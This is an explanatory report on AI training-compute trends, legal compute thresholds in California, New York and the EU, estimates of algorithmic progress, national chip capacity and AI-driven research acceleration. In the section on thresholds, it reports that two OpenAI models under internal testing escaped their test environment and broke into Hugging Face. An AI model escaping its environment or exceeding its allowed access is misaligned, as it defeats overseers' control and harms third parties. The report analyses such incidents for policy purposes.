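Many people took GPT-4.5 as a sign that larger pretraining runs no longer brought worthwhile gains. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, saw it as evidence that they still did, according to The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"*. He told Big Technology that OpenAI could now scale along two axes, pretraining and reasoning.

Some outside evidence supports Chen's view. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, fitted a curve of benchmark scores against pretraining compute to eight Llama 3 models. Assuming that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute, its improvement was on the curve or slightly above it. This support is weaker than it seems, because GPT-4.5 also benefited from two more years of improvements in training recipes. OpenAI says GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4's "computational efficiency" by more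 than ten times. If that means ten times as much capability per FLOP, GPT-4.5 should have scored far above a curve that allows only for extra compute.

The better argument for a pause concerns chips and prices. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that a GPT-5 on the old trend would have needed about 10^27 FLOP. Josh You, a data analyst interviewed for the article, estimated that this would take at least 200,000 chips. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025 but needed many of them to serve users and run experiments. Releasing a model a hundred times larger every two years requires computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which You considered unrealistic. He thought such a release every three years, which requires about fivefold annual growth, might be feasible.

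Reasoning training offered similar gains for a small fraction of the cost, so companies pursued it first. This advantage was bound to shrink as reasoning training grew. In September 2025, Epoch AI judged that this growth could not last much more than a year and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Josh You expected no new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027.

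Reinforcement-learning results also suggest that larger base models are still worth having. In the ScaleRL experiments, the larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, and had a much higher performance ceiling. GPT-4.5 may have looked poor partly because it had no reasoning training and OpenAI compared it to smaller models that did.

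By late 2025, the largest training runs no longer necessarily produced the best models. Most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 had used less than three times its compute, although growth of 5× a year would have allowed more than fifty times as much. xAI's Grok 4 had more pretraining than any earlier model but was not clearly better than GPT-5.

Epoch AI's growth rate of 5× a year, which still held in November 2026, fits a pause in scaling better than an end to it, but one or two slow years would barely change a trend fitted to six years of data. The growth rate also doesn't show whether the best models of 2026 came from the largest training runs.

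## Claude models of 2026 trained below a legal compute threshold

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some of them advanced the frontier of what AI could do. Safety laws in California and New York apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, because legislators expected the most dangerous models to need at least that much.

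### What the laws count

A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, introduced the threshold. The European Union set its own threshold ten times lower.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What counts towards it | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26 | Operations used to train the model | Reporting training plans, security measures and safety-test results to the federal government |
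| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | Everything meant to improve the model before release, including pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data | A presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 | The original training run plus fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other major changes | Publishing a report on the model and reporting safety incidents, with further duties for large companies |
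| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | 10^26 | Operations used to train the model | For large developers, publishing safety plans and reporting incidents |

A model's legal compute total can depend on whether the law counts the computing power used to generate synthetic data. Counting it would raise the total for Microsoft's phi-4 by about a quarter under the European definition. California's definition doesn't mention synthetic data.

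None of these rules weights an operation by its precision. An H100 chip can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. A developer could therefore run the same chips for the same number of days and end up above or below the threshold, depending on the number format.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the National Law Review, every developer of a model above the compute threshold must report safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or sooner in urgent cases. Large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework and normally send the state a risk assessment every three months. New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered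 models distilled from a larger one, if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. That would have closed a gap, since a distilled model's own compute total leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

The US order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, nearly five times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4. The threshold was meant for the next generation of models. GPT-4 was already above the European threshold by the same estimate.

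In the EU, the Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk, and a developer whose model is above that threshold can argue that it poses no such risk. In California, a state department must review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further laws. The findings don't mention frontier models that fall below the compute threshold.

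### More models above the line every year

Until Anthropic's disclosure, a common worry was that fixed thresholds would soon cover too many models. If training compute grows at the usual 5× a year, a developer whose largest run is a tenth of the threshold will cross it in less than a year and a half.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected how much compute developers would use for training and how they would divide it among models of different sizes. They forecast that by the end of 2028 there would be 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (90% ranges). They also expected the number of new models above each threshold to grow every year. Epoch AI projected about ten notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. It concluded that regulators would have to cope with large numbers of models or keep raising the threshold.

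Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the industry, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. This gave a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, which is steady enough that a regulator could plan its staffing around it. But as the threshold rises, it stops covering new models trained with amounts of compute that used to be regulated. These models are no safer than earlier ones trained with the same compute, and they are probably more capable because training methods have improved.

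### What Anthropic disclosed

Two Anthropic co-founders, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 had used under 10^26 FLOP. They had also led the 2020 paper on scaling laws that did much to make training compute a standard measure of progress. Kaplan (2026) mentioned the figure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which mainly answers a proposal to limit AI development by pretraining loss, and added that many of the models had used considerably less. McCandlish posted the same figure that day. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, he also clarified that it included reinforcement learning. The figure therefore covers roughly what California's law counts.

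Anthropic said that "most" of the models were below the line, but not which ones were above it, and those could be its strongest. In a comment under the post, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes his own estimates of training compute, reads the statement as compatible with totals above 10^26 for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and probably for Claude Opus 5.5. The models below the line would then include several versions of Opus from 4.5 onwards. The statement doesn't cover models that Anthropic was still training or used only internally. It also gives no lower limit, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and one trained with 9 × 10^24 would both fit the description, though only the first is above the European line.

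Even on the most cautious reading, the disclosure weakens the case for the 10^26 FLOP threshold. GPT-4.5 probably took about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and OpenAI said in early 2025 that it was not a frontier model. About a year later, Anthropic was advancing the frontier with roughly half as much compute or less.

### Why outside estimates were too high

Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. AI companies usually keep these totals secret, so outsiders estimate them from evidence such as a model's price, its test scores or the chips its developer owns. Each method requires an assumption about the developer's efficiency. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on McCandlish's post, Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, any method that assumes typical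 efficiency will overestimate its compute. Estimates based on benchmark scores are especially vulnerable, because gains from a better training recipe can be mistaken for the effect of a larger training run.

Nesov's estimate for the Opus 4 models shows how quickly such errors grow. He had worked partly from Anthropic's likely profit margin on running the models, and had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them. After the disclosure he guessed 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each. With the usual rule of 6 × parameters × tokens, these assumptions give:

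before: 6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^13) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

after: 6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

Nesov's estimate of the parameter count fell by less than a third, but his estimate of total compute fell by three quarters. This is because compute depends on the parameter count both directly and through the number of training tokens, and Nesov also halved the ratio of tokens to parameters. The new compute figure is still a guess, adjusted to fit what Anthropic said.

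The disclosure also weakens forecasts of how many models will cross a threshold, because those forecasts are based on outside estimates of past training runs. If the estimates for other developers are also too high, fewer models than expected will be above 10^26 FLOP in 2028. McCandlish said he had no access to other companies' figures, so Anthropic may be an exception.

### Effective compute

Kaplan's explanation for the low totals is rapid algorithmic progress, meaning better recipes. Effective compute combines that progress with training compute in one number:

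effective compute = training compute × g^t

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by g^t, where g is the yearly gain from better recipes and t is the number of years since a reference year. Suppose recipes improve sixfold a year. A model trained in 2026 with 5 × 10^25 FLOP then has an effective compute of 5 × 10^25 × 6^2 = 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP by 2024 standards. A developer using 2024 recipes would have needed that much compute to match it. If training compute also grows fivefold a year, effective compute grows thirtyfold a year.

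An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy used this measure, calling for a new round of testing once a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last one tested. A legislature would find effective compute harder to use because it depends on g. Anybody with the developer's records can add up a model's training operations, but researchers' estimates of g differ by more than a factor of ten.

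### Three ways to measure better recipes

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) puts the gain at about threefold a year. Its researchers collected more than 200 results from language models released between 2012 and 2023, all measured by loss on standard collections of text. They then fitted a scaling law like the Chinchilla formula, with two additions:

L = E + A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

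N and D are again parameters and training tokens, and t is the year of release. With the factors e^(at) and e^(bt), the formula models a newer model as if it were larger and had been trained on more text. From the fitted values, the researchers calculated that the compute needed for a given loss had halved about every eight months (range 5 to 14 months), a gain of 2.8× a year (range 1.8× to 5.3×).

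This method measures only what lowers pretraining loss, so it leaves out reinforcement learning, which was responsible for much of the progress after 2023. Ho and colleagues based their 2025 estimate of about sixfold on combined benchmark scores, which include those gains. On their original capability scale, growth in compute explains about 0.27 of the 0.55 units that the best models gained each year. Better recipes have to account for the other 0.28, which is as much as a developer would gain by using five to six times the compute.

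The estimated recipe gain depends heavily on the assumed slope, which is the capability gained from ten times the compute. The same calculation gives a gain of about threefold a year with the Llama 2 family's slope of 0.46, and eighteenfold with the Llama 3.1 family's 0.28. A smaller slope gives a larger estimate because it takes more extra compute to match what better recipes achieved.

The highest estimates measure how quickly other developers catch up. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites a range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The sixtyfold figure comes from Aaron Scher, who, like Barnett, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. To measure catching up, researchers choose a level of capability that some model has already reached and look for the later training run that matched it with the least compute. Progress looks faster by this measure partly because the first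 model to reach a level often uses more compute than necessary. Many people in the field think that Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 used large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient training methods, and including them raises the estimate a great deal. Later developers can also study published methods and train on the output of better models.

These effects distort estimates of how fast the best training recipes improve, but they are part of what a regulator needs to measure. A legislature wants to know how soon someone will be able to reproduce a dangerous capability with a training run below the compute threshold, and it matters little whether they do it through original research or by copying.

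These estimates also affect how much AI progress to credit to recipes. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years. Figures from Ho and colleagues attribute only about half of the growth to it. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of 60% to 80%, counting spending on data separately. Anthropic has the best information about its own models, but a company that believes its recipes are unusually good may not be typical.

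### Gains that appear only at large scale

A single yearly rate assumes that a better recipe saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started from an estimate, based on the 2024 study, that recipes had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of those years, and found that the innovations they tested together made training less than 10 times more efficient. Others, which they looked up in published research, added less than another factor of 10, so the total was under 100.

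Most of the missing efficiency depended on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The transformer's advantage grew as they increased the compute. By extrapolating this trend to the size of leading models and adding other published estimates, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency, most of it from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. The Chinchilla ratio also saved more compute at the scale of PaLM than at that of GPT-2.

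*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts design might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 for a training run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 for one of 10^25 FLOP. A researcher who tested it only at the small scale would see a 10% improvement and might not pursue it.

The "sixfold a year" figure therefore describes developers working near the frontier. Over the eleven years that Gundlach and colleagues studied, small models' gain of less than 100-fold works out to at most about 1.5× a year, compared with about 2.5× for the 22,000-fold estimate. A threshold near the top of the range thus goes out of date faster than a much lower one.

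### How fast a fixed line goes out of date

Suppose a dangerous capability takes exactly 10^26 FLOP to train today. The table gives the compute it would take later at each of the three rates.

| Years from now | Threefold gain a year | Sixfold | Sixtyfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

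The rate in the last column can't continue for long, because its figure for the third year is less than a six-hundredth of what GPT-3 took. The rate is more believable for the first few months after a new model comes out.

McCandlish said that Anthropic had called 10^26 FLOP a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that since June 2026 it had recommended 10^25 for large developers. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need 10^25 in about 15 months. At threefold a year it will take just over two years, and at sixtyfold about seven months. Lowering the threshold by a factor of ten therefore offsets roughly a year of progress, after which the legislature would have to lower it again.

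DeepSeek's R1 was below even the lower threshold almost two years earlier. DeepSeek pretrained its base model, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 4 × 10^24 with the highest published estimate for R1's reinforcement learning. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests.

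McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. This makes sense if competitors train their models less efficiently, because their best models would already be above 10^26 FLOP and subject to the law. But the added burden on Anthropic is probably modest, because it sells its models in Europe, where the threshold is already 10^25 FLOP.

The erosion matters more for proposals to ban training than for laws that require reports. Barnett describes an international agreement under which governments prohibit training runs above a compute limit and move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. As training recipes improve, governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and then start monitoring smaller groups of chips. In Barnett's extreme case, somebody could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card,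 and controlling compute would no longer work.

A card that sustained 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s for a year would do about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year, the card could train a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today in about six years. If it fell threefold a year, that would take about ten years. The results of Gundlach and colleagues suggest a longer wait, since many of the efficiency gains behind those rates shrink in small training runs. Barnett's proposal doesn't rely on this delay, because it would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Such research is much harder to check than the location of chips.

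backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements of this kind. One such proposal, called Plan A, would let developers publish better recipes freely, on the theory that every cluster large enough to exploit them would be monitored. If frontier models need less compute than its authors believed, smaller unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Nesov replied that it depends on which capabilities are dangerous. If Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and recipes have improved threefold since, a copy would still take 10^26. On those guesses, the models that most worry governments are still expensive to train, but the margin would last less than two years at sixfold a year before a copy took under 10^25.

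### Thresholds as a first filter

Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, had criticised compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed number written into law will fail to identify the dangerous models. The paper gives the example of Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. Llama's training took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a fifth of the roughly 3.8 × 10^24 used for Falcon. Hooker also pointed out that training totals do not include the effect of improvements made after training, such as letting a model reason for longer. The paper recommends thresholds that adjust over time, combined with other measures of risk.

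Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept much of this but argue that regulators should still use compute thresholds, though only to decide which models to examine more closely. Crossing a threshold should lead to notification, testing and risk assessment, and the results should determine which safety measures the developer must take. Compute suits the first step because it is easy to quantify and a developer knows the figure in advance. Before training starts, a regulator can ask how many chips a company has reserved and for how long. Heim and Koessler also want regulators to update the thresholds and combine them with other measures.

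Their defence is strongest against the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models. If a weak model crosses the threshold, its developer loses some time on tests and paperwork. Missing a dangerous model does more damage, because the law then requires no closer look. Anthropic's disclosure is evidence of this second error in California and New York. It supports Hooker's objection to fixed thresholds, but it doesn't show that a lower, regularly updated threshold would fail in the same way.

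A lower threshold would cover more models, as Kumar and Manning's forecasts for 10^25 show. SB 53's revenue condition limits the added burden, since the heaviest duties would still fall only on large companies. But under the same condition, a small company with an efficient training recipe could build a capable model without taking on those duties.

Even a well-chosen compute threshold does not determine which incidents a law should cover. In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). McCandlish blamed the law's reliance on 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI instead asked the state to extend the law to models still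 in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for break-ins of this kind (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

The text of SB 53 better supports OpenAI's diagnosis. Most of the incidents it requires companies to report involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and nobody reported any of these at Hugging Face. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP alone would probably not have made the break-in reportable.

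California is considering rules that rely less on the size of a training run. In November 2026 a state review recommended baseline safety standards for all AI companies and independent testing at every stage, including during training, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The review also proposed letting the state cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI. McCandlish likewise wants regulation to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research. Much of that research consists of experiments, whose compute isn't counted by a threshold for a single training run. California's decisions will matter elsewhere too, since SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026).

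## The computing power of companies and countries

Legal thresholds apply to the compute used for one training run, but developers also use their chips to run the experiments behind it and to serve the finished model to users. Installed computing power is the combined speed of all the AI chips a company or country has, whatever they are used for. Commentators often treat it as a sign of who leads in AI.

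### Counting the chips

An analyst calculates the total computing power of a company or country by multiplying the number of chips of each type by that type's rated speed and adding up the results. The usual unit is the H100 equivalent, the rated speed of one Nvidia H100. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) counts Nvidia's newer B200 as about 2.5 H100 equivalents and Huawei's Ascend 910C as 0.76.

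Companies rarely publish how many chips they have. Epoch AI (2026) starts from Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. It divides that half among them using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's capital spending.

Electricity capacity offers another way to estimate a company's computing power. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts these figures into about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100 equivalents. The last figure is consistent with reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. At $2 per chip-hour, that pays for about 900,000 H100s running all year, a little below the midpoint between the 2024 and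 2025 totals.

Chips also take time to install. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six.

### Rated speed and actual work

The rated speed of a chip depends on the precision of the numbers it handles. *Largest AI Data Center*, by Epoch AI, gives the H100's speed with 8-bit numbers as 1,979 trillion operations per second. Nvidia's specification is twice as high because it assumes that enough of a model's parameters are zero for the chip to skip half of the multiplications.

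| How the H100's operations are counted | One chip (trillion per second) | 100,000 chips (exaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers | about 1,000 | 100 |
| 8-bit numbers | 1,979 | 198 |
| 8-bit numbers, skipping zeros | 3,958 | 396 |

The same 100,000 chips can appear in a total as 100 exaFLOP/s (1 exaFLOP/s is 10^18 operations per second) or as nearly 400, depending on how their operations are counted. Epoch AI avoids some of this confusion by comparing all chips at 8 bits, whether the operations are on whole numbers or on numbers with a fractional part. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same method.

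But a comparison at 8 bits is only fair if both sides use 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's newest chips can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, but its older H200 can't. The think tank IFP estimated that if the United States let China buy H200s freely, the American advantage in computing power would be between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on how many China bought and how widely developers adopted 4-bit arithmetic.

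No chip reaches its rated speed for long. Meta reported using 38–43% of it when training its largest Llama 3.1 model, and poorly tuned workloads can use as little as 10–20%. One reason is that the chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them. Suppose a chip does 2 × 10^15 operations per second and reads 3 terabytes per second, and a 70-billion-parameter model takes up one byte per parameter:

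reading the parameters: 70 gigabytes / 3 terabytes per second ≈ 23 milliseconds

arithmetic for one token: 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP / (2 × 10^15 FLOP/s) = 0.07 milliseconds

If the chip generates text for one user at a time, its arithmetic units are busy 0.3% of the time. Serving about 300 users at once would make the arithmetic take as long as reading the parameters from memory, since the chip could use each parameter 300 times per reading. A chip with twice the rated speed and the same memory would be no faster for a single user.

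Training adds delays between chips, because thousands of them have to exchange results at every step. This matters for comparisons between Nvidia and Huawei. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's older 910B had a third of the H100's speed at a third of the price, which looks like equal value, but it warns that moving data is the other half of the comparison. Huawei is now working on connecting more chips into a single fast system and on the software that determines how much of their speed developers can use, according to Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*

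### Owners and users

Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 show why it also matters whose chips an analyst counts.

| Company | H100 equivalents | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | Chips owned, about half of them for cloud customers |
| Meta | 2.3 million | Chips owned, many of them for choosing posts and advertisements |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Chips used, mostly rented |
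| Anthropic | 1 million or more | Chips used, mostly rented |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | Chips used |

Google owns by far the most AI computing power, and Meta is second. But in May 2026 Epoch AI judged Google DeepMind to be behind Anthropic and OpenAI in programming by AI agents, and described Meta as trying to catch up. Google's AI researchers may not even have had more computing power than OpenAI's, because cloud customers and other Google products use so much of Google's total. The five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power.

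The user of a data centre can also change without its chips moving. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Tennessee with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, to Anthropic. That computing power is still counted as xAI's in a list of owners, although its competitor Anthropic is using it.

### China and the United States

China's industry ministry aims to have 9,800 exaFLOP/s of "intelligent computing" capacity by 2030, according to *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026). That equals about 10 million H100s if officials count 16-bit operations, or 5 million if they count 8-bit ones. The lower figure is about as much computing power as Google alone had bought by the end of 2025. Because the target is for capacity, China could meet it with machines that nobody uses.

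Estimates for individual sites are more informative. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye, who work with Epoch AI, bought satellite images of it and used the type, size and number of cooling units to estimate how much heat each building could shed, and so how much power its computers could draw. They left out a group of similar buildings that had too little cooling for AI chips. One image seemed to show water vapour above a cooling tower, and another showed the blur of moving fans, which suggested the buildings were in use.

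They concluded that about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones were running at Horinger, based on Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales and an assumed delay of four months between sale and use. Each 910C counts as 0.76 H100 equivalents, so the newer chips come to about 80,000, and the older ones bring the total to 81,000. The 90% range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000.

Horinger has about 7% as much computing power as SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest known AI data centre. The range for Horinger's computing power would by itself allow anything from 3% to 12%. Epoch AI's November dashboard gives a higher figure for Colossus 2, 1.5 million H100 equivalents, which would lower the percentage to 5%.

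Epoch AI estimates that Huawei as a whole had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips and 600,000 of its 910B chips by the end of March 2026. Together these equal roughly 0.9 million H100s, which is less than either figure for Colossus 2. Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. The gap between the largest sites is also widening. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will have 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028, when Meta's planned Hyperion site should have 3.7 million.

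Chinese models are much closer to American ones than one would expect from these figures. In *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, the commentator Parekh (2026) gives a rough estimate of the American lead as three to six months, growing to nine. According to Epoch AI's records, Horinger had about as much computing power in November 2026 as the world's largest site had in August 2024. If capability followed the size of the largest site, the best Chinese models would be 27 months behind.

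Part of the explanation is that nobody needs a site like Colossus 2 to train a leading model. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP. At 25% of its 16-bit speed, Horinger could do that much in two months:

10^26 FLOP / (81,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 25%) ≈ 4.9 million seconds, or 57 days

Chinese developers also use chips that don't appear in a total for China. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, says that China rents about a million H100 equivalents from foreign cloud services, twelve times Horinger's capacity, and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Parekh adds that Chinese developers use smuggled Nvidia chips and train models on the output of American ones, so these models benefit from American compute that no count of Chinese chips includes.

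The mismatch therefore shows that the size of a country's data centres is a poor guide to how up to date its models are, but not that chips matter little, because Chinese developers kept up partly by using other people's chips. Parekh reports that in November 2026 the US government and American AI companies moved simultaneously to block chip smuggling, the rental of chips abroad and training on the output of American models. If they succeed and the lag grows, that would be evidence that chips are important.

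A constant lag in months can also hide a growing difference in capability. A six-month lag meant a difference of 3 points on the ECI when the best models gained 6 points a year, and means 7 points at the current rate of 14 points a year. Comparisons of released models also leave out any models that American companies have built but not released.

### What companies use their chips for

Two companies with the same total computing power may improve their models at very different speeds, because one may use most of its chips for research and the other for serving customers. OpenAI's final training runs use a small share of its compute. GPT-4.5's final run probably cost less than a tenth of what OpenAI spent on compute for research and development in 2024. OpenAI's reported cloud spending for 2025 is $16 billion. Subtracting the $9 billion projected for research and development leaves about $7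 billion, presumably mostly for serving users.

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures about its own research compute. During one week in July, safety work used about 6% of the company's research and development compute and AI-driven research about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report how they divide their compute, how much of their research AI does and how well people oversee AI agents.

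Anthropic warns that the 6% understates its effort on safety, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model. The share of compute may understate AI's role in research for a similar reason. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that by August Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised. The figure is based on about 15,000 tasks from internal records, but Claude models rated them, which is a reason for caution.

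Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to regularly publish how they allocate their compute and let auditors check it. In their hypothetical example, a company slows its progress by cutting capabilities research from about two thirds of its compute to 20% and giving most of the rest to customers, while its total installed compute stays the same. They argue that companies could easily cheat the basic version of this scheme, for instance by labelling capabilities research as something else, but that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%.

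### Faster progress at Anthropic

The best argument for watching research compute comes from a dispute about why Anthropic's models have been improving faster. A METR team spent 11 weeks on the question and published its findings in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team studied training compute, staffing, employee surveys, and performance data for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

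METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively estimated that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, and that other causes were more important in late 2025.

The factor of two is uncertain. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Much of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Any change of pace measured on such an index depends on how it spaces its scores, which rests partly on an assumed curve. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that counting Anthropic's unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from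 1.7 to 1.9. METR also had stronger evidence than it could publish, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI must be helping researchers if METR is right. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capability depends on training compute as well as on recipes, so if training compute grows at its old rate, recipes have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Using a fivefold yearly gain from compute and a sixfold one from recipes, in powers of ten:

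old pace: 0.70 + 0.78 = 1.48 a year

doubled pace: 0.70 + 2.26 = 2.96 a year

Recipes would have to improve 2.9 times as fast. Cotra's own range is two to three times.

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so tripling their productivity doesn't triple the rate at which recipes improve. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and experiment compute stays fixed, the rate of progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

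Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects to the assumption that experiment compute stayed on its old path. A company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas ready to test has a strong reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses this formula:

progress in recipes ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI triples effective labour and Anthropic also triples research compute, progress triples. Labour contributes a factor of 3^0.55 = 1.83 and compute a factor of 3^0.45 = 1.64, so labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up and compute for 45%. Splitting METR's 80% in the same proportions attributes 44% to AI and 36% to research compute, and leaves 20% for other causes. With the extra compute, AI has to make researchers only three times as productive, instead of nine, to produce the same speed-up.

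METR's public findings don't exclude this explanation, because they rule out faster growth only in *training* compute. Anthropic's spending on compute also fits the explanation. It rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to nearly $10 billion in the third, according to Epoch AI's figures and Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At the usual fourfold yearly growth, it would only have doubled in that time. But Anthropic's revenue was also growing rapidly, so much of the new computing power may have gone to customers.

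Tadepalli infers the increase in research compute from what a sensible company would do, without having seen Anthropic's allocation. Tadepalli also assumes that extra compute costs no more than the compute before it. This is probably false, as Tadepalli concedes, because the company would have to buy scarce chips or take them from training and customers. AI's share would return to 80% if the cost of additional compute rose about two and a half times with every doubling.

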